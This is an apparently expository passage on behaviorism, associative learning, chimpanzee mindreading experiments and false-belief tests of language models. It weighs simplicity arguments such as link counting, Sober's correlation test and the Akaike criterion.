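L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so it is large when that probability was low. The derivative ∂L/∂w measures how L changes when w increases slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nobody posited this rule to rescue a theory. The model did learn by fitting statistics, whereas it was only a hypothesis that children learn to talk by conditioning. But the rule does not specify what mechanism the training produced, and people who say "just statistics" are usually making a claim about that mechanism too.

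Researchers also know exactly what text the model received. They can change one word and run the same network again, because it keeps no memory of the earlier trial. Skinner objected to inner states partly for a practical reason, which was that the middle link between stimulus and response is usually, as Hempel puts it, not open to observation and control. Researchers can observe and control what happens between a network's input and output, so people who posit an inner state and people who deny it can both test the claim directly.

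The comparison also depends on why behaviorist explanations became implausible. Fitzpatrick argues in *The Primate Mindreading Controversy* that the real objection was the difficulty of explaining how an animal could have acquired all the associations, not the number of them. The more situations animals respond to well, including unfamiliar ones, the less likely it is that each animal had the experience needed to form every association. He counts this as a kind of "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which holds that a learner knows more than its experience could have taught it.

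On that view, the history helps skeptics about language models in one way, because a large model trains on trillions of words and so could have learned an enormous number of narrow associations that no rat or child could have. Explaining its behavior with a long list of them is therefore less far-fetched than it would be for an animal. The objection is strong again when a model succeeds at something its training text demonstrably did not cover.

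### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Chomsky also thought statistics was the wrong tool for studying grammar. In 1957 he gave two sentences that had presumably never occurred in English, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. Only the first is grammatical, but he argued that any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English.

This is true of a model that only counts which words have followed which. But in 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira tried a slightly richer model, which puts a hidden class between each word and the next:

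P(next word | word) = the sum, over all classes c, of P(c | word) × P(next word | c).

The model learned sixteen word classes from newspaper text without being given them in advance. Words used in similar ways tend to share classes, so the model can assign a reasonable probability to a pair of words that never appeared together in that text. It rated Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. The classes are intervening variables, so adding a simple inner state let a statistical model draw a distinction that Chomsky had thought such models could not draw.

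Modern language models go much further, writing long stretches of grammatical text without programmers having supplied a grammar. In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, concluded that these models had undermined the arguments for innate principles of grammar, because they find grammatical structure by learning to predict text.

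In a reply the same year, Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz wrote that children learn to speak from several orders of magnitude less language than language models do. They compared drawing conclusions about people from language models to drawing conclusions about birds from airplanes. They also argued that a scientific theory has to give an explanation people can interpret, and that a network may predict well without giving one.

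The gap in data has since narrowed. In the BabyLM challenge, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child may have heard by age thirteen. The organizers reported that the best entries in the first round, in 2023, outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. These small models still learn from text alone and usually read it many times over, so they do not show how children learn. But they weaken the argument that learning grammar from a realistic amount of language requires built-in grammatical principles.

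Another dispute is about whether language models learn impossible languages, which no human community could naturally speak, as easily as real ones. Chomsky and others had claimed that they would, and so could not help explain why human languages are the way they are. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about learning in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English, for instance by shuffling the words or placing a marker of singular or plural a fixed distance after the verb, and trained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. But Imry Ziv and colleagues applied the same method to more languages and alterations in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real language and the impossible one about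 equally easily.

Language models seem to refute the claim that statistical learning cannot produce grammatical language, but not Chomsky's claims about how children learn it. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald similarly argue in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) that the models can help answer basic questions about language but do not replace linguistic theory.

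This complicates the argument from precedent. The critics of behaviorism were right that Skinner had not explained speech, but many of them underestimated what statistical learning could do. The later success of statistical learning does not show that Skinner was right either, because a language model, unlike a switchboard, computes many layers of internal activity between its input and its output.

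### Associative learning after behaviorism

Psychologists did not give up associative learning when behaviorism lost its dominance. Even Chomsky, in a later attack on Skinner in The New York Review of Books, distinguished Skinner's speculations about human behavior from his experiments on conditioning.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that researchers still use. When a signal such as a light comes before an event such as a shock, the strength V of the association between them changes by

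ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here λ is the greatest strength the shock can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present, and α and β set the speed of learning. The animal therefore learns only to the extent that the event surprises it. Suppose a rat has already learned that a light predicts a shock, so that V for the light equals λ. If a tone now accompanies the light, the difference in brackets is zero and the rat should learn nothing about the tone. Leon Kamin had found that rats in this situation learn very little about the tone. The theory is short and its mechanism is unsophisticated. It has known exceptions, but nobody has refuted it by pointing out that the mechanism is unsophisticated. The rule also has the same mathematical form as an early method for training artificial neurons, which later researchers extended to networks with many layers.

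A relative of this rule can account for latent learning. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies a model in which the animal learns, for each place, how often it can expect to reach every other place from there, giving more weight to visits that come soon. The value of a place s is then

V(s) = the sum, over all places s′, of M(s, s′) × R(s′),

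where M is what the animal has learned about moving around and R is the reward at each place. The animal can learn M in an empty maze. When food appears, only R has to change, and the values of all the places that lead there rise at once. This needs neither Hull's unnoticed rewards nor a full map. Because M depends on where the animal has actually gone, the model also suggests why the kind of exploration matters. The paper describes an older experiment in which some rats merely got used to being confined, while others explored a maze for five days and finished each run at the spot where food would later be. The kind of earlier experience had a significant effect on how the rats later learned to reach the food.

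In some mazes, the same rat can use either kind of mechanism. Mark Packard and James McGaugh (1996) trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze, always starting from the same side, and then tested them from the opposite side. A rat that had learned the place would go to the same arm as before, and one that had learned a turn would go to the opposite arm. Most rats went to the place after one week of training, but most made the turn after two. When the researchers temporarily inactivated the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain involved in habits, the rats trained for two weeks went to the place again, so they had acquired a habit without losing their knowledge of where the food was.

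## Chimpanzees competing for food: one inner state or many rules

After behaviorism lost its dominance, psychologists could again ask what animals understand about one another. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", an understanding that others want, see and believe things. Researchers now call an animal a mindreader if it forms beliefs about the mental states of others. A behavior-reader forms beliefs only about what it can observe, such as where another animal is facing and what that animal usually does next. Because the two can behave very similarly, much of the dispute has been about which explanation is simpler.

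In the 1990s most specialists thought that chimpanzees did not understand seeing, mainly because of experiments that Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published in 1996. In these experiments, chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. They preferred a person who faced them to one who had turned her back, but they begged just as often from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. But this was an odd situation for a chimpanzee. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, points out that the animals needed hundreds of training trials to learn that they had to choose between two people. Chimpanzees also normally compete for food that one of them can keep, rather than helping each other find it.

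### Food that only one chimpanzee can see

Hare, Call and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, made chimpanzees compete for food. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) They put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in cages on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. Both could look into the room under partly raised doors. One piece lay in the open, and the other lay on the subordinate's side of a barrier, where the dominant could not see it. A dominant takes nearly all the food it can see and reach, so the subordinate's best chance was the hidden piece. Subordinates went for the hidden piece much more often than for the other.

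The subordinate chimpanzees might have avoided whichever piece of food the dominant was moving toward. To rule this out, the researchers gave subordinates a small head start, and on some trials they kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen. The subordinates still preferred the hidden food. *Do capuchin monkeys know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, 2003) reported that capuchin monkeys with a head start did not go first for the hidden food, so a head start can expose a simpler strategy.

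Other controls tested other explanations. If chimpanzees simply prefer to eat beside a barrier, a transparent one should work as well as an opaque one, but they showed no preference when the barrier was transparent. If the dominant's posture or stare warns subordinates away from a particular place, it should do so even when the subordinates can't see the food there. But when the researchers put food where only the dominant could see it, subordinates chose between the two places at random.

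### Food that the dominant saw earlier

The next experiments tested whether subordinates keep track of what a competitor saw earlier. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested 33 pairs of chimpanzees for 16 trials each, with nine animals serving as subordinates. The subordinate always watched as the experimenters put food on its side of one of two opaque barriers. In the uninformed condition, the experimenters kept the dominant's door shut while they hid the food. In the misinformed condition, the dominant saw the food go behind one barrier, but the experimenters then shut its door and moved the food behind the other. Each condition had a control in which the dominant watched everything.

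In all four conditions, the subordinate faced the same scene when it had to decide, with two barriers, food behind one of them and a closed door across the room. Subordinates got more of the food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than when it had watched. The published test statistics imply that in each comparison eight of the nine subordinates differed in the predicted direction and the ninth did not differ. Their performance did not change detectably over the four sessions, so they probably did not learn the difference during the experiment. Uninformed and misinformed dominants were not much less active as competitors than dominants in the controls. They stayed away from the barriers in 11% of trials, compared with 7.6% in the controls.

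Subordinates were bolder in the misinformed condition than in the control, even though the dominant had watched the first hiding. This is evidence against the explanation that subordinates held back when the dominant was informed because a dominant watching the hiding frightened them.

In a second experiment, a dominant watched food being hidden. During a 90-second delay, the experimenters either left that dominant in place or replaced it with another that had seen nothing. Seven of eight subordinates got more of the food against the newcomer (again going by the test statistics), and the eighth did equally well against both. So subordinates could remember which individual had been watching.

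In a third experiment, the experimenters hid two pieces of food, and the dominant knew where only one of them was. Subordinates were expected to prefer the other piece, but they showed no significant preference. Hare and colleagues suggest that many dominants had learned to follow the subordinate wherever it went, which would make it pointless for the subordinate to consider what they had seen. Dominants followed the subordinate in 34% of trials. The researchers also suggest that keeping track of two hidings may be too much for a chimpanzee. Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing the result, so they are accommodation. They also make the mindreading theory longer, since it now needs an exception for two pieces of food.

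### Tunnels and a noisy door

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) replaced the dominant chimpanzee with a person sitting in a booth. The person had a piece of food on each side and could pull either one out of the chimpanzee's reach. The chimpanzee could approach both sides unseen but then had to reach for the food through either a clear tunnel or an opaque one.

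Chimpanzees preferred the opaque tunnel from the first trial. They had no such preference in a control where the person put out the food and walked away. When the person stayed, they could see both pieces of food, and the opaque tunnel hid only the chimpanzee's arm, so a rule such as "take food that the competitor can't see" doesn't explain the choice.

In a second experiment, which philosophers who discuss it call the trapdoor task, both tunnels were clear and the person looked away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened. Chimpanzees preferred the silent one. The tunnels didn't differ in what the person could see, so a rule about barriers or eyes doesn't explain this choice either.

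### The logical problem

Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, accept that a skeptic can explain each of these results by a learned rule that does not mention seeing. But they object that the skeptic needs a different rule nearly every time, and that there is rarely any evidence that the animals had the experience needed to learn it. They say this "patchiness of coverage" makes the explanation seem ad hoc. The single hypothesis that chimpanzees understand what others can see covers most of the experiments.

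Povinelli and Vonk (2003) had already argued in *Chimpanzee minds* that mindreading was the more complex explanation. A chimpanzee cannot observe another's mental states, so to infer that a dominant has seen some food, it must first notice that the dominant was there and facing the food. It could predict the dominant's behavior directly from that observation. A mindreader therefore needs concepts of mental states in addition to every concept of behavior that a behavior-reader has. Povinelli and Vonk call the concepts of behavior "behavioral abstractions". For example, a chimpanzee might form the idea of a threat display after seeing many animals bristle and purse their lips.

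Their argument became known as the logical problem. If an experiment gives a chimpanzee an observable cue to what a competitor sees, the chimpanzee could also use that cue to predict the competitor's behavior without thinking about seeing. Success cannot show whether the chimpanzee thought about what the competitor saw, and further controls of the same kind won't help.

The behavioral rules can be more unified than Tomasello and Call suggest. Povinelli and Vonk explain the 2001 results by supposing that a subordinate avoids food if this particular dominant was present and facing the food when it was put in its current place. This one rule covers the uninformed dominants, the misinformed dominants and the newcomers. It needs an addition about clear lines of sight to cover the transparent barrier, and it does not cover the tunnels.

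The two sides are counting different things, so both could be right. Tomasello and Call count the rules a theorist has to write down, which measures theory simplicity. Povinelli and Vonk count the kinds of concept in the chimpanzee's head, which is closer to mechanism simplicity. Fitzpatrick calls the first kind of simplicity psychological unity and the second parsimony of mental representation.

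Halina answers the logical problem by comparing it to Hempel's dilemma about theoretical terms. In her view, it is a general skeptical argument that applies to every theoretical claim in science, so psychologists can have evidence about apes without solving it first. She says they first change what a competitor can see while keeping the rest of the situation as similar as possible, and check whether the chimpanzee reacts. Then they produce the same visual state in many ways. For example, a competitor may not see the food because it is facing away, has its eyes closed or is behind a barrier. If chimpanzees treat all these cases alike, the most obvious thing they could be responding to is that the competitor doesn't see the food.

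This is a good reply to the claim that the experiments provide no evidence at all. But it doesn't rule out some other concept that covers the same cases.

### Nine links or six

Povinelli and Vonk assume that adding an inner state always increases how much the animal must represent. The psychologist Andrew Whiten argued in 1996 that it can reduce how much the animal must represent. His argument goes back to Neal Miller, who applied it in 1959 to thirst, an example Skinner also used.

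Going without water, eating dry food or being injected with salt solution each makes a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often and put up with more bitter quinine in the water. A theory without thirst needs nine links to explain this, one from each cause to each effect. Adding thirst reduces the number to six, with three links from the causes to thirst and three from thirst to the effects.

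In general, m cues and n responses need m × n direct links, but only m + n links through one inner state. The inner state therefore saves links when

m × n > m + n, which is the same as (m − 1) × (n − 1) > 1.

| Cues | Responses | Direct links | Links through one inner state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

With only one response, n − 1 is zero, so the inner state always requires one extra link, however many cues there are.

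This weakens the argument from unity for the food-competition studies of 2000 and 2001. The studies used many cues, including opaque and transparent barriers, open and shut doors, and a change of dominant chimpanzee, but they measured essentially one response, whether the subordinate went for a piece of food. By this count, Povinelli and Vonk are right that a state of "he sees it" adds a link without removing any. The mindreading explanation may seem much shorter partly because readers already know that walls block sight and glass doesn't, so they don't notice that the chimpanzee needs those links too.

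Positing one inner state reduces the number of links only if that state controls other things chimpanzees do besides taking food, such as following the gaze of others and using visual gestures more when someone can see them. If four cues to whether another animal can see affect taking food, gesturing and following gaze, separate rules need twelve links, one from each cue to each response. One inner state needs only seven, four from the cues to the state and three from the state to the responses. Counting links therefore supports mindreading only if researchers study several responses and show that the same cues affect all of them.

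Even then, the count does not show which structure the animal has, because a chimpanzee with nine separate habits would behave the same way on average as one with six links through a single inner state.

### Chains and forks

The philosopher Elliott Sober worked out what data could distinguish these structures, and he summarizes his analysis in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading* (2018). He begins with a causal chain in which a stimulus affects one response. For a behavior-reader the chain might be:

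stimulus → belief about the dominant's behavior → response.

For a mindreader it has another link:

stimulus → belief about the dominant's behavior → belief about the dominant's mind → response.

If researchers record only how often the response follows the stimulus, they can make either chain match that frequency exactly by choosing suitable probabilities for its steps. No number of such trials could therefore show whether the extra variable is there.

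Two models can explain how one stimulus affects two responses. In the first, the stimulus produces a single inner state that affects both. In the second, a separate path leads from the stimulus to each response. Under the second model, once the stimulus is fixed, knowing that an animal gave one response doesn't help predict whether it will give the other. Statisticians say that the stimulus screens off one response from the other. Under the first model, the responses should stay correlated even with the stimulus fixed, because each is a sign of whether the animal was in the inner state.

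Sober proposes combining the two experiments by Melis and her colleagues. A chimpanzee would choose between the clear and the opaque tunnel and, immediately afterward, between the noisy and the silent trapdoor. A mindreading chimpanzee could think that the person might notice her in either task, and having that thought in one task would make it more likely in the other. A behavior-reading chimpanzee would have one rule about opaque things and another about quiet things. These cues have no observable property in common, so Sober expects no correlation between the two choices if chimpanzees only read behavior.

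Suppose that a chimpanzee is worried about being noticed on half of all occasions. When it is worried, it chooses the stealthy option 90% of the time in each task, and otherwise it chooses at random. Overall it will take the opaque tunnel 70% of the time and the silent trapdoor 70% of the time. It will do both with probability

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.53.

With two separate rules that had the same success rates, the chimpanzee would choose both the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. This small difference means that the chimpanzee chooses the silent trapdoor 76% of the time after taking the opaque tunnel, but only 57% of the time after taking the clear one. With separate rules, both figures would be 70%.

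If the chimpanzee were always worried about being noticed, it would take both stealthy options with probability 0.9 × 0.9, and the choices would be uncorrelated even though the same state influenced both. A missing correlation is therefore weak evidence against a common state unless that state varies while the stimulus stays the same.

Hunger or caution could also produce a correlation between the tasks. A hungry chimpanzee might grab at the nearest food in both, and a cautious one might hesitate in both and choose more carefully. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure hunger and caution separately, or add a third task that hunger and caution affect but the risk of being noticed doesn't.

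### Noticing and detecting

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, objects that a behavior-reader might also show the correlation. A mindreader connects the tunnel and the trapdoor through the idea that a competitor who sees or hears something will notice it. Andrews replaces "notice" with "detect", which doesn't require a mind. Litmus paper, for example, detects acid by changing color. A chimpanzee could learn that it gets to keep food when others don't detect it, as when it hides behind a rock or suppresses its usual food call. It could then choose the opaque tunnel and the silent trapdoor for the same reason, without any concept of seeing or hearing.

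In Povinelli and Vonk's version of behavior-reading, a chimpanzee has general categories of behavior and knows how they go together, rather than having a set of unconnected habits. Their view allows one of these categories to cover both sight and sound. If one does, both hypotheses predict the correlation, and Sober recognizes that his experiment cannot distinguish between them.

Andrews's objection also removes much of the difference in length between the two explanations, since "It chooses what the competitor won't detect" is as short as "It chooses what the competitor won't notice". A behavior-reader with the single concept of detection doesn't need many separate rules, so unifying the results is no longer a reason to favor mindreading.

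A correlation would still be evidence against two separate rules and for some common inner state, but it would not show whether the content of that state is "he sees me" or "he will react".

### What the chimpanzees could have learned

Fitzpatrick objects to both behavior-reading and behaviorism because the animals may not have had the chance to learn all the rules. He holds that appeals to simplicity carry weight only when a more specific fact of this kind supports them.

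He gives the example of a transparent barrier. If captive chimpanzees had rarely competed for food around transparent objects, a behavior-reader could not have learned from experience how transparency affects what a dominant does. A mindreader could work it out by reasoning about whether the dominant can see the food, or by noticing that it can itself see through the barrier and imagining itself in the dominant's place. Supposing that the rule is innate solves the problem only if transparent barriers were common where the ancestors of chimpanzees lived.

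This argument gives skeptics something definite to answer, but it depends on the chimpanzees' past experience, which nobody knows well. Melis and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that their chimpanzees had ever stolen food from someone they could only partly see. Fitzpatrick asks whether there is good evidence for that, and whether the animals could have generalized from other occasions when they approached food under cover.

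He also suggests ways to test whether chimpanzees rely on learned regularities. If they do, they should sometimes apply those regularities too widely or too narrowly. Researchers could put a frame around the transparent barrier or change its color. These changes wouldn't affect what a dominant chimpanzee can see, but they might confuse an animal that had learned a narrow rule.

Experiments can also measure how easily chimpanzees learn such rules. In one condition, Melis and colleagues rewarded them for responding to an arbitrary cue that predicted what the person would do but was unrelated to what she could see. The chimpanzees did not learn to use it. If they easily picked up regularities in behavior, they should have learned this one, so the skeptic has to explain why they learned the rule about tunnels but not the rule about the arbitrary cue.

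Fitzpatrick doubts that a purely behavioral concept could serve in place of a concept of seeing. It would have to be broad enough to cover unfamiliar cues but narrow enough that a chimpanzee could have acquired it, and it could not be a mental concept under another name. "Detects" seems broad enough, but a chimpanzee that has never seen a transparent barrier needs some way to judge that a dominant chimpanzee will detect food behind it, and remembering past thefts may not be enough.

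### Why a chimpanzee might want a shorter theory

Sober also compared the hypotheses by the Akaike criterion, which penalizes adjustable parameters. Hayley Clatterbuck thinks his approach doesn't solve the logical problem. According to The Brains Blog, which hosted a symposium on her 2015 article, she proposes instead applying such criteria to the chimpanzee's own mental model of other animals. Like a scientist with a small sample, a chimpanzee must use a few old cases to predict what a dominant will do in new ones.

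Suppose a young chimpanzee has watched ninety encounters, spread evenly over three cues to what a dominant chimpanzee can see and three things the dominant might do. If it learns a separate rule for each of the nine combinations, it has only ten encounters per rule, and a few coincidences could easily mislead it. If it instead assumes that all three cues affect one state in the dominant, which then affects all three behaviors, it has six links to learn and can use thirty encounters for each. If that assumption is roughly true, its predictions about new encounters should be better on average.

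This gives mindreading a possible adaptive advantage, which Morgan's argument for his canon required of any higher faculty. A mindreader that learns from fewer examples benefits even if a behavior-reader could eventually learn to do the same things. This also answers Povinelli and Vonk's claim that representing mental states would add nothing, since it might help the animal learn.

But this is a reason evolution might have favored mindreading, not evidence that chimpanzees evolved it. A chimpanzee whose single inner concept was "detects" would need just as few links.

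### Buckets, goggles and the meaning of an inner state

Before the food-competition studies appeared, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, dismissed all of these arguments from simplicity under the heading "Procrastination". Premack and Woodruff had suggested that an ape could only be a mentalist because it was not intelligent enough to be a behaviorist. Heyes replied that nobody had defined intelligence or simplicity well enough to say which way of predicting others is easier for an ape. If the claim is only that mindreading is easier for us to understand, that may reflect our education more than anything about apes. She also showed that each argument works about as well in reverse, and concluded that "we need more strong experiments, not more weak arguments".

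Her own proposal became known as the goggles test. Povinelli and Vonk think the usual experiments can't succeed, but they accept this kind. In their version, a chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and can't see, then puts on a blue one and can. It then meets two people, one wearing the red bucket and one wearing the blue, and can beg from either. The color is an arbitrary cue, and the chimpanzee has never watched anyone else wear either bucket, so it has had no chance to learn how people behave in them. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, they say, it probably represents her as seeing.

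Karg (2015) describes a related test in which some human infants tried on an opaque blindfold and others tried on a trick blindfold that they could see through when it was close to their eyes. A blindfolded experimenter then turned toward an object. The infants who had worn the opaque blindfold followed her gaze less than those who had worn the trick one. Andrews reports that chimpanzees passed a version of the goggles test in research by Karg and colleagues in 2015, and that ravens passed one in 2016.

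These results are harder for a behavior-reader to produce than a preference for hidden food, because they require the animal to apply its own experience to someone else. But Andrews had argued years earlier that even this test would not show whether chimpanzees understand that others see. A chimpanzee with the red bucket on its head may realize only that it can't do things, such as find its food or avoid the wall, and not that it can't see. It could then expect anyone else in a red bucket to be equally helpless, and so not beg from her.

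Derek Penn and Povinelli replied in 2007 that the chimpanzee would have to understand a general condition, an inability to see what is going on, not just a tendency to bump into things. Andrews answers that one could just as well call this inability a lack of information. The infants' test is somewhat harder to explain by helplessness, since following someone's gaze doesn't depend on whether she can act on what she sees. Still, an infant might have learned only that nothing interesting happens where people in such blindfolds are facing.

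How much this matters depends on how mindreading is defined. Whiten required only an intervening variable that groups different situations by the mental state behind them, and Penn and Povinelli accepted a similar definition in 2007. By that standard, the varied cues in the food-competition studies and the goggles results are good evidence that chimpanzees read minds. A stricter standard requires the chimpanzee to represent the state *as* seeing, and success in these tests does not show that it does.

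Andrews suspects that the stricter question divides knowledge of behavior too sharply from knowledge of minds. Someone who thinks a mental state is just whatever plays a certain role between perception and action would probably agree that an animal tracking this role is tracking the mental state. For anyone who keeps the division, evidence that one inner state unifies a chimpanzee's responses is not yet evidence that the state represents something mental.

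## False-belief tests on language models: counting adjustable parameters

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs by telling them a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. They then ask where Sally will look for it when she comes back. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished what Sally believes from what is true. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first test of this kind in 1983, and children usually start to pass at about age four. Chimpanzees can't be asked the question in words, but language models can take the test unchanged, so the dispute about mindreading in apes has started again about models.

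### Passing the standard stories and failing altered ones

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024) that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorized the answers. Each task had control stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model got credit only if it answered every version correctly. Kosinski argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text.

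Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already replied to an early version of this work in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the standard version, still answered as though the character believed the label.

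A year later, Natalie Shapira and colleagues tested models on six sets of social reasoning tasks in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, named after the horse Pfungst studied. They found some ability, but it was not robust, and concluded that the models relied on shortcuts.

The shortcut explanation of GPT-3.5's answers about the popcorn bag was both the shorter theory and the one with the simpler mechanism. The rule "the character believes the label" explains the answers for both the ordinary bag and the transparent one, while the theory that the model tracks beliefs needs an exception for transparent bags. But the label rule doesn't apply to Sally's marble, so a skeptic needs another rule for objects that move.

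Failing an altered story also doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues apply Chomsky's distinction between competence (what a system can represent and infer) and performance (what it does on a particular occasion). When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. A model might likewise overlook the word "transparent" in a familiar story and still be able to reason about what people can see. This defense can become accommodation too, unless its supporters say what distracted the model and check whether it does better without the distraction.

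### Models of 2025

Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, which they ran both with and without reasoning. All got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories. On a harder version, which asks what one character thinks another believes, only Grok-3-mini made a mistake.

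These stories are famous, so the researchers also wrote fourteen new ones, two for each of seven alterations based on Ullman's. With reasoning on, the models scored between 85% and 100% on ten of the fourteen. Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. In one of these stories, Jake puts toys in a box and then labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why, so they gave it half marks.

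No model fully solved any of the other four stories. In two of them the object is inside a transparent container, and in the other two it is on top of something, so a character returning to the room would see it at once. In a summary of its reasoning about one of these stories, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and concluded that the character would look in the old place. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models fail because these stories require picturing a scene, but they proposed this after seeing which stories the models failed. Claude might equally have recognized a familiar test and given the usual answer. The chimpanzees in Hare's experiments did not have this difficulty with a transparent barrier.

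Two stories per alteration is a very small sample, and the results do not cover models released since. Still, they show that small changes to a false-belief story no longer always make a language model fail.

Some larger benchmarks show a different weakness. De Haan and colleagues reprint results for somewhat older models on a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief questions. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. The averages, 68.0% for o1-preview and 59.5% for GPT-4o, don't show this difference. A model that always named the object's old location would get every false-belief question right but do very badly on true beliefs, so o1-preview may have partly followed that rule.

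Smaller models can also rely on the order of events. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han used stories in which two people paint a cup different colors and an observer sees only one of them do it. A Qwen model with 3 billion weights chose the color the observer saw 87% of the time. But its accuracy changed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter acted last, which suggests that it tended to repeat the last color mentioned. The three 7-billion-weight models they tested did well in either order. According to Steele and colleagues, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) also found that sensitivity to what characters know increased with size across 41 models.

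### The Akaike criterion

These results show that it matters whether researchers describe a model by one success rate or by several. A separate rate for each kind of story always fits the results at least as well, but the extra rates may only be fitting luck. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a way to weigh the two considerations:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters in the hypothesis, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the actual results under the hypothesis with its parameters at their best-fitting values. The natural logarithm of the likelihood, ln L, is closer to zero when the fit is better. A lower AIC is better; a closer fit lowers it, and each parameter raises it by 2.

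The penalty corrects for a predictable error. Fitting a parameter partly fits chance variation in the results, which makes ln L about half a unit higher, on average, than the parameter's true value would. An equally large set of new results has different chance variation, and there the same fitted parameter makes ln L about half a unit lower, on average, than the true value would. The fit to old results therefore overstates the fit to new ones by about one unit per parameter, and ln L − k removes this excess. Multiplying by −2, by convention, gives the AIC.

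### One success rate, two or six

Suppose researchers give a model six types of standard false-belief story, with 50 stories of each type. (All the numbers here are invented.) The model gets 45, 44, 46, 43, 45 and 47 right, for a total of 270 out of 300.

One hypothesis is that the model has the same success rate on every type. The best-fitting rate is 0.9. The likelihood multiplies 0.9 for each right answer and 0.1 for each wrong one, so

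ln L = 270 × ln 0.9 + 30 × ln 0.1 = −97.5,

and the AIC is 2 + 195 = 197. The rival hypothesis has six separate rates, 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94. It raises ln L to −96.4, but it has five more parameters, and its AIC is about 205. The single rate wins.

Using six rates instead of one improved ln L by only 1.1. Even if the true rate were the same for every type, chance alone would improve it by about 2.5 on average. If the true rate is 0.9, the number of right answers out of 50 typically falls within about two above or below 45, so scores between 43 and 47 are no reason to think some types are harder for the model than others.

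Suppose the last three types are altered stories, and the model gets 45, 44, 46, 15, 12 and 18 right. A single rate of 0.6 fits badly because it is much too low for the standard stories and much too high for the altered ones. Using six rates is much better, but using two, 0.9 for standard stories and 0.3 for altered ones, is better still.

| Stories | Success rates fitted (k) | −2 ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
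| Six standard types | 1 | 195.0 | 197.0 |
| Six standard types | 6 | 192.8 | 204.8 |
| Three standard, three altered | 1 | 403.8 | 405.8 |
| Three standard, three altered | 2 | 280.8 | 284.8 |
| Three standard, three altered | 6 | 278.6 | 290.6 |

So the criterion does not always select the simplest hypothesis. It favors distinguishing standard from altered stories because doing so greatly improves the fit, but it rejects finer distinctions that improve the fit only slightly.

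### What the criterion leaves open

The AIC ranks statistical hypotheses by how accurately they can be expected to predict new results of the same kind. It therefore concerns only one form of theory simplicity. It does not rank processes by sophistication, so it cannot show whether a model tracks beliefs. A belief-tracking model and a model that uses one shortcut for all six standard types, such as naming the object's original location, might both have a single success rate of 0.9 across those types.

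Two rates are just as ambiguous, because the model might use a shortcut that fails on altered stories, or it might track beliefs but overlook the words that describe a container as transparent. To tell which, researchers need other evidence, such as results from more carefully designed stories or measurements of the network's internal activity.

The criterion does not rank networks by size either. The one-rate hypothesis has k = 1 whether the network has 7 billion or 405 billion weights.

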